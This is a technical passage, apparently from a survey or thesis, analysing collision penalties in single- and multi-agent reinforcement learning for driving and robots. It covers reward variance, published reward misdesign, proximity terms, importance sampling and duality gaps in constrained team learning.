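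Even with a penalty of 100,000, a reckless policy that gains 0.1 still has the higher expected return if it crashes less than once in a million runs. The tolerated crash rate is about the gain divided by the penalty $r$, so a designer who wants a rate ten times lower needs a penalty ten times higher.

### How the penalty drowns the rest of the return

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that such penalties make the return extremely noisy. The variance of the return $R$ is the average of $R^2$ minus the square of the average of $R$. Crashes alone contribute $pr^2$ to the average of $R^2$, and the other runs cannot make it smaller. The average of $R$ is at most $pr + (1-p)$ away from zero. Therefore

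$$\operatorname{Var}[R] \;\ge\; pr^2 - \big(pr + 1 - p\big)^2 \;\approx\; pr^2,$$

where the approximation holds for small $p$ and $r$ of at least $1/p$.

With $p = 10^{-4}$ and $r = 10^5$, the first term is 1,000,000 and the second is about 121, so the standard deviation is about 1,000. The average over $n$ independent runs has a standard error of $1{,}000/\sqrt{n}$. After 10,000 runs the standard error is 10, as large as the penalty's effect on the expected return. Reducing it to 0.1, the difference between the two driving styles, takes 100 million runs, about 10,000 of which end in a crash.

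A smaller penalty reduces the noise, but only so far. The table uses the penalty $2/p$, which is just large enough whatever recklessness gains.

| Crash probability | Penalty | Standard deviation of the return | Average number of runs per crash | Runs for a standard error of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 200 | 20 | 100 | 40,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20,000 | 200 | 10,000 | 4 million |
| 1 in a million | 2 million | 2,000 | 1 million | 400 million |
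| 1 in a billion | 2 billion | 63,000 | 1 billion | 400 billion |

Learning suffers from the same noise. A policy-gradient algorithm, the kind that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use, estimates how to change the policy's parameters $\theta$ from

$$R \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t),$$

averaged over a batch of runs. The sum is the direction that makes the actions of a run more likely, so the update reinforces the actions of runs with high returns and discourages those of runs with low returns. Suppose each batch has 1,000 runs and the policy crashes once in 10,000. About 90 per cent of batches then contain no crash, and the algorithm updates the policy as if there were no penalty, which favours recklessness. In most of the others, a single crash contributes 100 to the size of the average return, while all the other runs together contribute at most 1. The update discourages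 every action in the crashed run, whether or not it had anything to do with the crash. In the double merge, a run has about 250 of them.

A standard way to reduce this noise is to subtract a baseline, such as the average return, from $R$. In the example the average is about −10, so an ordinary run now counts as roughly 10 and a crash as −99,990, and the noise barely falls. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a better baseline would have to be estimated from the same rare crashes. They did use shorter runs, of 20 to 30 steps instead of 250, to train the networks that label the other cars once a car has decided to change lanes. Each update then involves fewer irrelevant actions, but crashes remain just as rare.

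They also point out that a learner needs about $1/p$ runs on average to see one accident, and they treat this as a lower limit for any algorithm that optimises the expected return. The limit applies only to learners that must have accidents to find out about them. A learner with a good model of the dynamics, such as the method of Thomas and colleagues, can simulate them instead. $p$ also changes during training, because it is the crash rate of the current policy. An untrained policy crashes often, so it can learn a lot from a penalty quickly, but each further tenfold reduction in the crash rate takes about ten times as many runs to detect. The argument is therefore a strong one against relying on a penalty to reach one crash in a billion runs, but it is only weak evidence against using a penalty to go from one in ten to one in a hundred.

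### What published driving rewards tolerate

In practice, designers have chosen penalties far below these break-even values. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing settings. Their tests compare the total reward $G$ of three trips, in which the car stays parked, reaches its destination, or drives well until it crashes halfway. The example of the stalled car that does better by crashing than by waiting also comes from this paper.

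Nine of the ten rewards allowed the comparison. Seven of them gave a higher total to the trip that ended in a crash than to staying parked. For the other two, Knox and colleagues computed an indifference point, the success probability $q$ at which driving and staying parked have the same expected total:

$$G_{\text{parked}} = q\,G_{\text{success}} + (1-q)\,G_{\text{crash}}.$$

At that point there are $q/(1-q)$ successful trips for every crash, and each crashed trip covers half the route, so the distance driven per collision is $q/(1-q) + 0.5$ route lengths. The reward is strict if driving is worth it only when this distance is very long.

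Neither reward was strict by this measure. Under the more risk-averse one, driving would still be better than staying parked, even for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as the researchers' estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. For that estimate, they multiplied the age group's crash rate by 37, the increase in risk that an earlier study attributes to a blood alcohol level of 0.08 or more.

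The drunk-driver comparison is rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, where human crash rates are the wrong standard. The calculation also ignores discounting, which most of the publications used in training. More importantly, an indifference point does not predict how often the trained car will crash. A car that arrives safely earns more than one that crashes, so a learner may become much safer than the reward requires. The test shows how little the reward discourages crashes when driving safely means losing time or progress.

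Trial and error may explain the low penalties. All eight research teams that described their design process to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward until the algorithm learned a satisfactory policy. A penalty tuned to one algorithm and amount of training may not suit a better algorithm, which may find risks that increase reward and that the original algorithm missed.

Later reviews have mostly classified rewards. Abouelazm and colleagues call for a framework to validate rewards, and *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2025) sorts reward terms by purpose and by whether they are dense or sparse. But the indifference test is easy to apply to newer rewards. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) gives a car 25 for arriving, −10 for hitting another vehicle and −15 for hitting a pedestrian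 or cyclist. On these end-of-trip rewards alone, with zero for staying parked, the indifference point for vehicle collisions is a success rate of $10/35$, or 29 per cent. Driving therefore earns more on average than staying parked even if the car crashes in 70 per cent of its trips. To make the break-even rate one crash in 10,000 trips, the penalty would have to be about 250,000.

*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in stretches of 3.2 seconds. A stretch with a collision returns −5, and the car loses all the reward it would have earned afterwards. Suppose a fast stretch is worth 20, a slow one 15, and later driving another 50. The fast stretch is then better if its chance of a crash is below 5/75, about 7 per cent. If the car kept the later reward after a crash, the limit would be 20 per cent, so ending the episode can deter crashes more than the penalty does. The method applies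 further penalties outside this reward, so the trained car may well be more careful than this calculation suggests.

### Raising the penalty

Published penalties may be too small, but increasing them did not eliminate collisions in ElSayed-Aly and colleagues' experiments on grid maps, and it created new problems. With independent Q-learning, in which each agent estimates the value of its own actions and ignores the other agent's, journeys became much longer, and on the MIT and SUNY maps the agents learned to give up on their targets to avoid the penalty. With CQ-learning, collisions fell quickly at a fairly low penalty, though not reliably to zero.

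The remaining collisions are weaker evidence than they seem, because 5 per cent of actions during testing were random. If each agent makes these choices separately, a ten-step episode has a 64 per cent chance of containing at least one random choice, and an agent waiting beside another can cause a collision with a single wrong move. Some of the remaining collisions may therefore come from policies that would have been safe without random actions. A larger penalty cannot fully correct this, because standard Q-learning values each action as if the agent would choose the best one at every later step, so it does not teach an agent to leave room for its own future random moves. On the MIT map, where the independent learners had no collisions at the usual penalty, a larger one could only make the results worse.

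The abandoned targets are better evidence. If an agent collides in one out of ten attempts while learning, any penalty above about 1,000 makes its expected loss from collisions larger than the reward of 100 for reaching its target, so staying away looks better. An optimal policy would still go to the target, since a safe route exists. But once the agent stops trying to reach the target, it no longer gathers the experience it needs to find that route.

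A policy can also stop moving because the reward gives it no reason to move. *DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) trained a car in simulated city traffic with a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. On test routes, the car averaged 0.45 kilometres per hour and never reached a destination. Standing still is an optimal policy under this reward as long as nothing hits the car, so the algorithm found what the designer had specified. This car needed a reward for progress, but the grid agents already had one and needed a better way to learn.

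### Penalising danger before contact

Dense proximity terms penalise agents for getting too close to each other, which happens more often than crashing, so the learner doesn't have to rely on rare crashes. Suppose a car comes too close to another in one run out of ten, and one in a thousand of these near misses becomes a crash. Estimating the crash rate to within about 10 per cent takes 100 crashes, or a million runs, while estimating the near-miss rate equally well takes about 900 runs. The learner can therefore reduce near misses long before it has seen many crashes. This makes the car safer only if the near misses it learns to avoid are the ones that lead to crashes.

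Hao (2026), in *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation*, compared the two kinds of penalty directly. A simulated robot arm had to reach a goal past two pillars that moved slightly at random. The policy received no information about the pillars, but their average positions never changed, so it could learn them from experience. Passing through a pillar cost 0.2 per step and did not end the episode. The proximity term charged, for each pillar, up to

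$$1.5\left(\frac{80 - d}{80}\right)^2$$

per step, where $d$ is the distance to the pillar's surface in millimetres. The charge is zero from 80 millimetres outwards and rises to 1.5 at the surface. Hao trained the arm with pillars of radius 30 millimetres and then tested it with thicker ones.

| Reward | Collision penalty per step | Smallest distance to a pillar in training conditions | Safe arrivals, radius 30 mm | Safe arrivals, radius 40 mm | Safe arrivals, radius 55 mm |
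|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No proximity term | 0.2 | 9.6 mm | 92.5% | 32.9% | 9.5% |
| No proximity term | 5 | 9.9 mm | 94.8% | 24.4% | 8.8% |
| No proximity term | 10 | 17.3 mm | 90.2% | 55.6% | 18.0% |
| With proximity term | 0.2 | 47.9 mm | 94.3% | 94.3% | 89.4% |

The results are averages over 30 training runs at the penalty of 0.2 and over 10 at the higher penalties. Raising the penalty to 10 cut the collision rate from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent of episodes in the conditions the arm had trained in. It did much less to create a safety margin, because neither a near miss nor a wide detour incurs a collision penalty. As the goal was to arrive quickly, the arm learned to pass close to the pillars, and it hit them when they were thicker. The proximity term kept the arm further away but lengthened its path by about 19 per cent.

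The proximity term also helped the arm learn to avoid collisions sooner. All 30 training runs with the term reached and kept a zero collision rate in periodic tests, half of them by the first test after 15,000 steps. Without it, 21 runs did so, typically after 120,000 steps, and in the other nine the arm was still colliding when training ended at 150,000 steps. However, at the end of training, the arm reached slightly fewer goals with the term (93.5 per cent) than without it (99 per cent).

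In Hao's preliminary runs, a collision ended the episode. Without the proximity term, the arm collided in every training episode. Hao treats this as a failure to learn, which the rest of the reward may explain. The arm lost 0.05 plus its distance to the goal in metres at each step. If it stayed 0.2 metres away for a full episode of 100 steps, it would lose about 16 after discounting. An early collision would end these losses for a penalty of 0.2, the value used in the main experiment. Reaching the goal would be better still, but the arm may learn to crash before it learns to get there. Ending the episode on a collision therefore deters crashes when the agent expects to earn reward later, as in *Beyond Policy Support*, but encourages them when it expects losses.

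A proximity or risk term does not always reduce collisions to an acceptable rate. In *Balancing Progress and Safety* (2025), a car trained with a graded measure of risk collided in 38.8 per cent of test drives in dense traffic, compared with about 62 per cent under two simpler rewards. That is a large improvement, but crashes were still far from being too rare to learn from.

Huang and colleagues went further and removed the explicit penalty. Their reward comes partly from vision-language models, which relate images to text. One model compares an overhead view of the traffic with descriptions of a clear road and of two collided cars. Another describes the danger in the camera images when a detector finds a pedestrian, cyclist or animal. The car uses these models only in training. At the end of training, the car hit something in 19 per cent of episodes with a collision penalty, and hit another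 vehicle in 23 per cent without one. On test routes it averaged 0.2 collisions per episode either way, but its success rate fell from 57 to 50 per cent without the penalty.

The penalty therefore added little once the reward already reflected danger, although small effects would be hard to detect with only three training runs and ten test routes. The car without a penalty was still unsafe, and at the end of training 27 per cent of its episodes included a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist. Even without a penalty, hitting another vehicle ended the episode, so the car could lose future reward by doing so. All of these experiments train a single agent, with the simulator controlling any other traffic, so they do not test whether the same rewards would work for several agents that learn together.

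### Raising the penalty gradually

Knox and colleagues consider the objection that a realistic collision penalty would teach an unskilled policy not to drive at all. They propose starting with a small penalty and increasing it as the policy improves, until it reaches the value that reflects the acceptable risk. Suppose a successful trip earns 1 and staying parked earns nothing. For a policy that crashes on one trip in ten, driving is worthwhile only if the penalty is below 9. Once it crashes on only one trip in 100, the penalty can rise to nearly 99, and at one in 10,000, to nearly 10,000. A penalty of 100,000 from the start would make staying parked the better choice at all of these stages.

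The designer can also vary the difficulty of the task, as Su and Aouf do with their sequence of mazes. Knox and colleagues suggest starting from a good policy, as Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues had already done by imitating human drivers. These methods address the risk of giving up, but the last stage of training is just as noisy, because by then the policy seldom crashes and the penalty is at its highest.

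### Better estimates of value

Part of the noise comes from learning the task value and the expected collision penalty together, though they are easier to learn separately. In the overtaking example, the returns of accident-free runs have a standard deviation of at most 1, so 100 such runs are enough to estimate their average with a standard error of at most 0.1. A critic that learns the two quantities separately, like the one Tabas and colleagues use, can keep the noise from crashes out of this estimate. Estimating the expected collision penalty still takes as many crashes as before.

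A critic can also spread the information in each crash over more runs. Suppose one run in 1,000 enters a dangerous situation, and one in ten of those runs ends in a crash with a penalty of 100,000. Once the critic has learned that the average penalty in that situation is 10,000, the algorithm can discourage every entry into it, even when no crash follows. A signal of 10,000 once in 1,000 runs has a variance of about 100,000, a tenth of the variance from rare crashes alone. But the critic first has to learn this average, and it takes about a million runs to see 100 crashes, so the objection of Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues to baselines applies to the critic too.

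### Sampling dangerous situations more often

Simulation can produce dangerous situations on purpose. Engineers already use it this way to measure failure rates, because plain sampling is inefficient. *Safe Start* (2026) explains that the most likely estimate of a very small probability from a moderate sample is zero. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) describes a four-legged robot with a failure rate of 0.036 per cent, or about one failure in 2,800 trials. Observing 100 failures would take about 280,000 trials, and 50 trials on the real robot would have less than a 2 per cent chance of including even one.

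Importance sampling draws dangerous situations more often than they occur. To compensate, it weights each result by the situation's true probability divided by its probability in the simulator. Suppose one run in 1,000 starts at a risky crossing where the policy crashes one time in ten, and that it never crashes elsewhere. The overall crash probability is again 1 in 10,000. If the simulator starts half of all runs at the crossing, each of those runs has a weight of $0.001/0.5 = 0.002$. A crash now occurs in one run out of 20 and counts as a loss of 200 instead of 100,000. The expected loss is still 10, but the variance falls from about a million to about 1,900. A standard error of 0.1 therefore takes about 190,000 runs instead of 100 million.

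Leaving out the weights changes the objective, because the learner then treats the crossing as if it were 500 times as common. At the crossing, this has much the same effect as making the penalty 500 times as large. That may be acceptable when safety matters far more than speed, but it may also make the agents too cautious there.

The gain depends on knowing where failures are likely. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) notes that the best approach is to sample only failures, in proportion to how likely each one is, but finding them is the original problem. The variance also tends to grow exponentially with the number of random quantities. If a method changes the odds at each of 100 steps, the weight of a run is a product of 100 factors. That product is about 0.00003 if every factor is 0.9 and about 14,000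 if every factor is 1.1, so a few runs can dominate the average.

*Robust Importance Sampling for Rare Events via Constrained Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) describes two common problems with learned sampling methods. When failures are extremely rare, the early samples contain too few of them for the method to learn where to sample. Even after training appears to have succeeded, the importance weights may be so uneven that the variance is infinite, which cannot happen with plain sampling of a bounded loss. The paper restricts the sampling distributions to a family that avoids the second problem.

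The dangerous situations also change during training as the policy improves. If the agents in the example learn to handle the crossing but begin to crash elsewhere, half of the simulated runs still go to the crossing. Crashes elsewhere each have a weight of about 2 and appear half as often as under plain sampling, so their contribution to the variance doubles. The designer then has to find the new danger and change the sampling again.

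## What changes when several agents learn at once

Better estimates and sampling help a learner find the best policy for a given penalty. But when several agents choose their actions separately, even the best policy available to them can cause collisions, no matter how large the penalty is.

### Two robots at a crossing

The following example is constructed, not taken from an experiment. Two identical robots meet at a crossing, and each either goes or waits. If one goes and the other waits, the one that goes earns 1 and the other earns 0.9. If both wait, neither earns anything. If both go, they collide and each loses $r$. The robots train by self-play, meaning that both run copies of the same policy, and nothing they observe tells them apart. The policy can therefore only set a probability $q$ of going, which is the same for both. Each robot's expected reward is

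$$U(q) = 1.9\,q(1-q) - r q^2,$$

which is highest at

$$q = \frac{0.95}{1.9 + r}.$$

| Penalty $r$ | Best $q$ | Meetings per collision | Both wait | Expected reward per robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 9 | 45% | 0.31 |
| 10 | 0.080 | 157 | 85% | 0.076 |
| 100 | 0.0093 | 11,500 | 98% | 0.0089 |
| 1,000 | 0.00095 | 1.1 million | 99.8% | 0.0009 |

No finite collision penalty $r$ brings $q$, each robot's probability of going, down to zero. When $q$ is small, a robot's expected gain from going is about $1.9q$, while its expected loss from collisions is only about $rq^2$, because a collision requires both robots to go. For a small enough $q$, the gain exceeds the loss. Raising the penalty makes collisions rarer, but mainly by making both robots wait more often.

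If the robots try again whenever both have waited, then with $r = 10$ and a discount factor of 0.9 per attempt, the best $q$ is about 0.055, and one encounter in 35 ends in a collision. With $r = 100$, one encounter in 230 does.

With a priority rule, such as "the robot on the right goes first", the robots earn 1 and 0.9 at every meeting and never collide, even with $r = 0$. The rule works only if both robots know it and each can observe which side it is on.

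The finite-penalty theorems do not cover this case because they assume a single decision-maker. A central controller could order one robot to go and the other to wait, but the shared policy cannot. It can rule out collisions only by making both robots wait forever, which earns no reward. The extension that Thomas and colleagues sketch for random outcomes also fails here because it needs a gap in risk between acceptable and dangerous actions. The risk of going equals the other robot's $q$, which shrinks towards zero as the shared policy becomes more cautious. Nangue Tasse and colleagues also allow random outcomes, but their probabilities belong to a fixed environment, whereas here they change with the policy being optimised.

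### Learning while the others change

Two robots with separate policies could coordinate by having one always go and the other always wait, but this arrangement is difficult to reach. Suppose each robot learns from its own reward, with $r = 10$. If the other robot goes with probability $p$, going earns $(1-p) - 10p$ on average and waiting earns $0.9p$, so going is better whenever $p$ is below about 8.4 per cent. If each robot has recently gone in 5 per cent of meetings, each learns from experience that going is worth 0.45 and waiting 0.045, so both start to go more often. If both switch to always going, they collide at the next meeting, although each had good evidence that going was safe.

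Researchers call this problem non-stationarity. For each agent, the other agents are part of the environment, so the environment changes whenever they learn, and old experience becomes misleading. Another example is the two robots that speed up together at a crossing, which motivated MACPO's method of updating agents one at a time.

*On the Duality Gap of Constrained Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Huang and Zhou, 2024) gives an example in which two agents that update their policies in parallel never meet a safety condition. Each agent repeatedly chooses 0 or 1, and the condition requires their choices to match for at least 90 per cent of discounted time. The algorithm improves the safety score while the condition is violated and the reward otherwise. Suppose the first agent starts by choosing 0 with probability 0.4 and the second with probability 0.6. Each shifts towards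 the action the other currently favours, so the first moves towards 0 and the second towards 1. Because they move at the same rate, their probabilities of choosing 0 always add up to 1, and so their actions never match more than half the time. A multiplier method finds the best policy in one iteration here, because it solves the whole team's problem for each multiplier instead of letting each agent adjust to the other's last policy.

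Centralised training reduces non-stationarity. A critic that takes every agent's actions as input can learn that each robot loses 10 when both go, which stays true however often either robot goes. In a longer task, the critic's estimates also depend on what all the agents do later, so they still become outdated as the policies change.

### Taking turns in a constrained potential game

*Provably Learning Nash Policies in Constrained Markov Potential Games* (Alatur, Ramponi and colleagues, 2024) removes the moving target by letting only one agent change its policy at a time. The method applies to Markov potential games, which have a single function $\Phi$ of the joint policy that changes by the same amount as an agent's return whenever that agent alone changes its policy. The crossing is such a game, with $\Phi$ equal to 0 if both robots wait, 1 if exactly one goes, and $0.1 - r$ if both go.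 When one robot is already going and the other switches from waiting to going, the second robot's reward falls from 0.9 to $-r$, and $\Phi$ falls by the same $0.9 + r$.

A constrained Markov potential game is a Markov potential game with limits on expected costs. Alatur and colleagues study coupled constraints, where the cost depends on what several agents do together. Their main example is collision avoidance. They look for a Nash equilibrium, which here means a joint policy that satisfies the constraints and in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy while still satisfying them.

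The algorithm starts from a joint policy that satisfies the constraints. In each round, every agent finds its best policy assuming the others keep theirs, which is an ordinary single-agent constrained problem. Only the agent with the largest improvement then changes its policy. The algorithm stops when no agent can gain more than half the permitted error $\varepsilon$.

When collisions are banned at the crossing, both robots can start by waiting. Either could gain 1 by going, so the algorithm picks one robot to go. In the next round, that robot would lose by waiting and the ban prevents the other from going, so the algorithm stops at a collision-free equilibrium. If both robots had switched from waiting to going at once, they would have crashed.

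The procedure always ends, because each change raises $\Phi$ by more than $\varepsilon/2$ and $\Phi$ is bounded. In a cooperative task of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, $\Phi$ is the team's return and cannot exceed 10, so an error $\varepsilon$ of 0.1 allows fewer than 200 changes. All the intermediate policies satisfy the constraints. When the agents must learn how the environment works, Alatur and colleagues bound the number of samples. If a simulator can start from any state, the bound grows as $H^8/\varepsilon^3$, where $H$ is the number of steps per episode. If the agents must explore safely without such a simulator, it grows as $H^{10}/\varepsilon^5$. Doubling the length of the task multiplies these bounds by 256 and 1,024, respectively. Actual learning may need far fewer samples, since these are upper limits, but they give only a weak guarantee for long tasks.

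A Nash equilibrium can also be a poor outcome. Suppose two robots pass each other in a corridor. Each earns 1 if both keep left and 2 if both keep right, and they collide if they choose differently. Keeping left is an equilibrium because neither robot can switch alone without a crash, so robots that take turns improving their policies never leave it.

A collision penalty makes the same trap harder to escape for agents that learn by trial and error. If the other robot keeps right with probability $x$, keeping right is the better choice only when

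$$x > \frac{1+r}{3+2r}.$$

Without a penalty, the threshold is one third. With a penalty of $r = 10$, it is 48 per cent, and it approaches one half as $r$ grows. The penalty does not change which convention is best, but it widens the range of starting points from which the robots learn the worse one.

### Deciding which agent to blame

A collision involves at least two agents, and the penalty does not indicate which of them could have prevented it. Suppose robot A stops to let another robot pass, and robot B drives into it from behind. If B would have hit A whatever A did, the penalty affects all of A's actions equally in the long run and only adds noise. But if B hit A because A stopped, the penalty discourages A from stopping. With a penalty of $r = 10$ and B failing to brake at one stop in 50, stopping lowers A's reward by an average of 0.2, in addition to the 0.1 it loses by letting the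 other robot cross first. A may then learn not to yield, even though the problem is B's braking.

Sharing a collision penalty across a team makes the credit assignment problem worse in one respect. If ten robots work in five separate pairs and every robot loses reward whenever any pair crashes, each robot's return also varies with crashes in the other four pairs, which it cannot influence. If the crash risks are equal and independent, the variance from crashes is five times as large as when each pair is penalized only for its own crashes, and each robot needs about five times as many runs to learn equally precisely.

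A more exact method compares what happened with what the same agent might have done instead. Kahe and Kebriaei (2024), in *A Distributed Primal-Dual Method for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization*, base each agent's update on the quantity

$$A_i(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \sum_{a_i'} \pi_i(a_i' \mid s)\, Q\big(s, (a_i', a_{-i})\big),$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the estimated value of the joint action $a$ in state $s$ and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of all the other agents. The sum is the average value over agent $i$'s own possible actions while the others keep theirs. Suppose the team loses 20 whenever B drives on, whatever A does, and B brakes nine times out of ten. A's actions all have the same value of −20 when B drives on, so the difference is zero and A gets no blame. For B, the average is −2, so driving on scores −18 and braking scores 2.

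The calculation requires an accurate estimate of $Q$, which must still be learned from rare crashes. Each agent must also see what the others did. Kahe and Kebriaei tested their method on a cooperative Cournot game, an economic model in which producers decide how much to make, so their results do not show how well it assigns blame for collisions.

Even accurate individual credits can miss the danger of a joint action. Chen and colleagues define an advantage gap as the largest difference between the benefit of a joint action and the sum of the average benefits of each agent's own action. The gap is zero only if the value of a joint action is a sum of separate terms, one for each agent. A collision penalty at the crossing can't be written as such a sum, because it applies only when both robots go, and a sum that is zero in every other case would also be zero when both go. If both robots always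 wait, each robot's individual credit for going includes no collision penalty, but they crash if both go. The advantage gap then equals the full crash penalty. The error bound for Chen and colleagues' parallel algorithm includes this gap divided by $(1-\gamma)^2$, which multiplies the gap by 100 at a discount factor of 0.9.

### Conventions that fail with a new partner

Robots trained in separate pairs can be safe with their own partners and still crash into robots from another pair. Suppose two pairs learn to use the crossing, and the robots can now tell which side they are on. One pair learns that the robot on the right goes first, and the other learns that the robot on the left does. Partners never collide in training under either rule.

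Now a robot from one pair meets a robot from the other. Both go if each arrives on the side that has priority under its own convention, and otherwise both wait. When the sides are random, half of these meetings end in a collision. If every pair picks its convention by coin toss, robots from different pairs have conflicting conventions half the time, so a quarter of their meetings end in a collision.

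No collision penalty during training would prevent robots that learned different conventions from colliding when they meet. Each convention avoids collisions among the robots that learned it, so the penalty $r$ does not affect their returns, and raising it gives them no reason to prefer the convention that other robots use. Testing the robots with their training partners would not reveal the problem either. The designer has to impose a common rule, or train and test each robot with partners that follow different conventions.

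### Unsafe and useless behaviour

Standing still and abandoning the task are the best documented side effects of penalties. Huang and colleagues' car hardly moved, and heavily penalised agents gave up their goals in tests by ElSayed-Aly and colleagues and by Zhang and colleagues. Constraints and filters can also lead to such behaviour. MACPO's agents often retreated into corners, and some of Vinod and colleagues' drones deadlocked.

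Caution can also cause collisions. Amaya-Corredor and colleagues sometimes saw this in their agents at very high safety weights. An agent that swerves suddenly is harder for its neighbours to avoid than one that keeps its course.

The evidence that agents end an episode early to escape further penalties is less direct. Hao's robot arm may have learned to crash for this reason, but Hao did not test that explanation, and the experiment involved only one arm. The problem could be worse with several agents, because one agent's crash may end the episode for all of them. Suppose a stuck robot expects to lose 1 per step for another 20 steps, and a collision ends the episode with a penalty of 10 for each robot involved. By driving into a neighbour, the stuck robot loses 10 instead of 20, while the neighbour loses 10 and whatever reward it would still have earned.

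Forcing others to yield is a prediction from the reward, not an observation from these experiments. At the crossing, once robot A is certain to go, robot B earns 0.9 by waiting and loses $r$ by going, so B yields at any penalty. A thereby earns 1 instead of the 0.9 it would have earned by yielding. Pushing in pays as long as B fails to yield with a probability below

$$\frac{0.1}{1+r},$$

which is about 0.9 per cent at $r = 10$. A higher penalty makes pushing in riskier for A, but it also gives B a stronger reason to learn to yield reliably. If the designer charges only the robot that drives into the other, A may be able to push in at no risk to itself. A shared reward removes A's motive, because the team earns 1.9 whichever robot goes first.

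Individual rewards lead to blocking in a similar way. Suppose a robot in a doorway can remove a 2 per cent risk of collision by standing still for one more step, which reduces its reward by 1. With a collision penalty of $r = 100$, waiting avoids an expected loss of 2, so the robot waits. If three robots behind it also lose 1 each, the team loses 4 from the delay. Sharing the collision and time penalties across the team would let the robot take this into account, but its reward would then be a noisier measure of the effects of its own actions.

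### Why a search over penalties can fail for a team

Paternain and colleagues showed that, for a single controller, searching over penalty weights works as well as solving the constrained problem directly. Chen and colleagues proved that this does not hold for a team whose agents randomise independently. Alatur and colleagues proved that it also does not hold for constrained Markov potential games, and warned that the search can return unsafe policies.

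In the example that Chen and colleagues use, two agents repeatedly choose 0 or 1 and earn 1 at every step in which they choose the same action. The discount factor is 1/2, so the highest possible return is 2. There are two safety scores. One counts the discounted steps at which both agents choose 0, the other those at which both choose 1, and each must be at least 1/8. If the agents choose 0 with fixed probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the problem is

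$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{p_1,\,p_2}\quad & 2p_1p_2 + 2(1-p_1)(1-p_2)\\
\text{subject to}\quad & 2p_1p_2 \ge \tfrac18, \qquad 2(1-p_1)(1-p_2) \ge \tfrac18.
\end{aligned}$$

For any value of $p_1p_2$, the return is highest when the two probabilities are equal. If both equal $p$, the constraints require $p$ to lie between 1/4 and 3/4. The return $2p^2 + 2(1-p)^2$ grows as $p$ moves away from 1/2, so it is highest at the ends of this range, where it equals 5/4.

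The search over weights arrives at a different number. With multipliers $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ on the two safety scores, the Lagrangian is

$$2p_1p_2(1+\lambda_1) + 2(1-p_1)(1-p_2)(1+\lambda_2) - \tfrac18(\lambda_1+\lambda_2).$$

If one agent's probability is fixed, this expression is linear in the other's, so some best policy is always deterministic. The agents both choose 0 if $\lambda_1$ is the larger multiplier and both choose 1 if $\lambda_2$ is. The highest value of the Lagrangian is therefore

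$$2 + 2\max(\lambda_1,\lambda_2) - \tfrac18(\lambda_1+\lambda_2).$$

Its minimum is 2, at $\lambda_1 = \lambda_2 = 0$. The duality gap is $2 - 5/4 = 3/4$.

The gap affects training. With both multipliers at zero, the method has the agents always choose 0, which violates the second constraint. With a step size of 0.1, $\lambda_2$ rises to 0.0125 and $\lambda_1$ stays at zero, so the agents switch to always choosing 1. That violates the first constraint, so $\lambda_1$ rises to 0.0125, $\lambda_2$ drops back to zero, and the agents return to 0. They alternate forever, and every policy violates a constraint. The parallel algorithm failed in the earlier example, but here it approached the best policy with $p = 1/4$ from five starting points and satisfied both constraints after about 2,500 iterations.

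Chen and colleagues also bound how far the multiplier method's policies can violate the constraints. The bound includes twice the duality gap, which more training does not remove, but their own example exceeds it. The theorem weights each violation by the largest permitted multiplier, which is about 14.7 here if one measures the available safety margin at $p = 1/2$. Every policy violates one constraint by 1/8, so the weighted violation is about 1.83, while the bound approaches 1.5. The proof chooses a new comparison multiplier at each iteration, but its inequality needs a fixed one. The failure of duality does not depend on this theorem, but a designer should not rely on the bound for a single trained policy.

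### What independent agents cannot mix

The alternation would be harmless if the agents could toss one shared coin before each run and both follow the result. They would then both always choose 0 in half of the runs and always choose 1 in the other half, which satisfies both constraints on average and earns the full return of 2. If each agent tossed its own coin, their actions would match in only half of the runs, and the average return would fall to 1.

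For one controller, the zero gap rests on the fact that any mixture of two policies' occupation measures belongs to a third policy. Chen and colleagues show that independent agents must satisfy an additional equation. When there is only one state, it says that the share of time spent on a joint action equals the product of the agents' separate shares,

$$\nu(a_1,a_2) = \nu_1(a_1)\,\nu_2(a_2).$$

Suppose the robots at the crossing let A go first in half of their meetings and B in the other half. If each robot instead decided independently whether to go, with probability one half, both would go at once in a quarter of the meetings. The mixture of the two safe policies is safe, but robots that randomise independently cannot carry it out.

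A fairness rule can therefore force collisions. Suppose each of two robots must be the only one to go in at least 20 per cent of meetings. If they choose independently, each must go with a probability of at least about 0.28, so they collide in at least 7.6 per cent of meetings, whatever the penalty. They cannot meet a required share above 25 per cent at all. A traffic light that both can see would let them meet any required share up to 50 per cent without colliding.

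A common clock can serve the same purpose when the agents meet repeatedly. In the example with the gap of 3/4, the agents could both choose 0 at step 3, counting from zero, and 1 at every other step. Step 3 has a discounted weight of exactly 1/8, so both constraints hold and the return is 2. The example needs randomness only because its policies cannot depend on the time. In a single meeting, a clock helps only if the robots use it as a shared signal.

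### Private information is not the cause

Khan and Subramanian (2023), in *Cooperative Multi-Agent Constrained POMDPs*, claimed that the duality gap is zero even for teams in which each agent sees something different. In their model, each agent acts on a common history of observations and a private one. The agents randomise independently, the number of actions is finite and costs are bounded.

Khan and Subramanian later corrected their 2023 result. In *On Equivalence Between Decentralized Policy-Profile Mixtures and Behavioral Coordination Policies* (2025), they state that independent randomisation generally produces a non-convex set of occupation measures, so the gap may be positive. The 2023 proof relied on a minimax theorem that requires convexity, so its conclusion does not hold in general.

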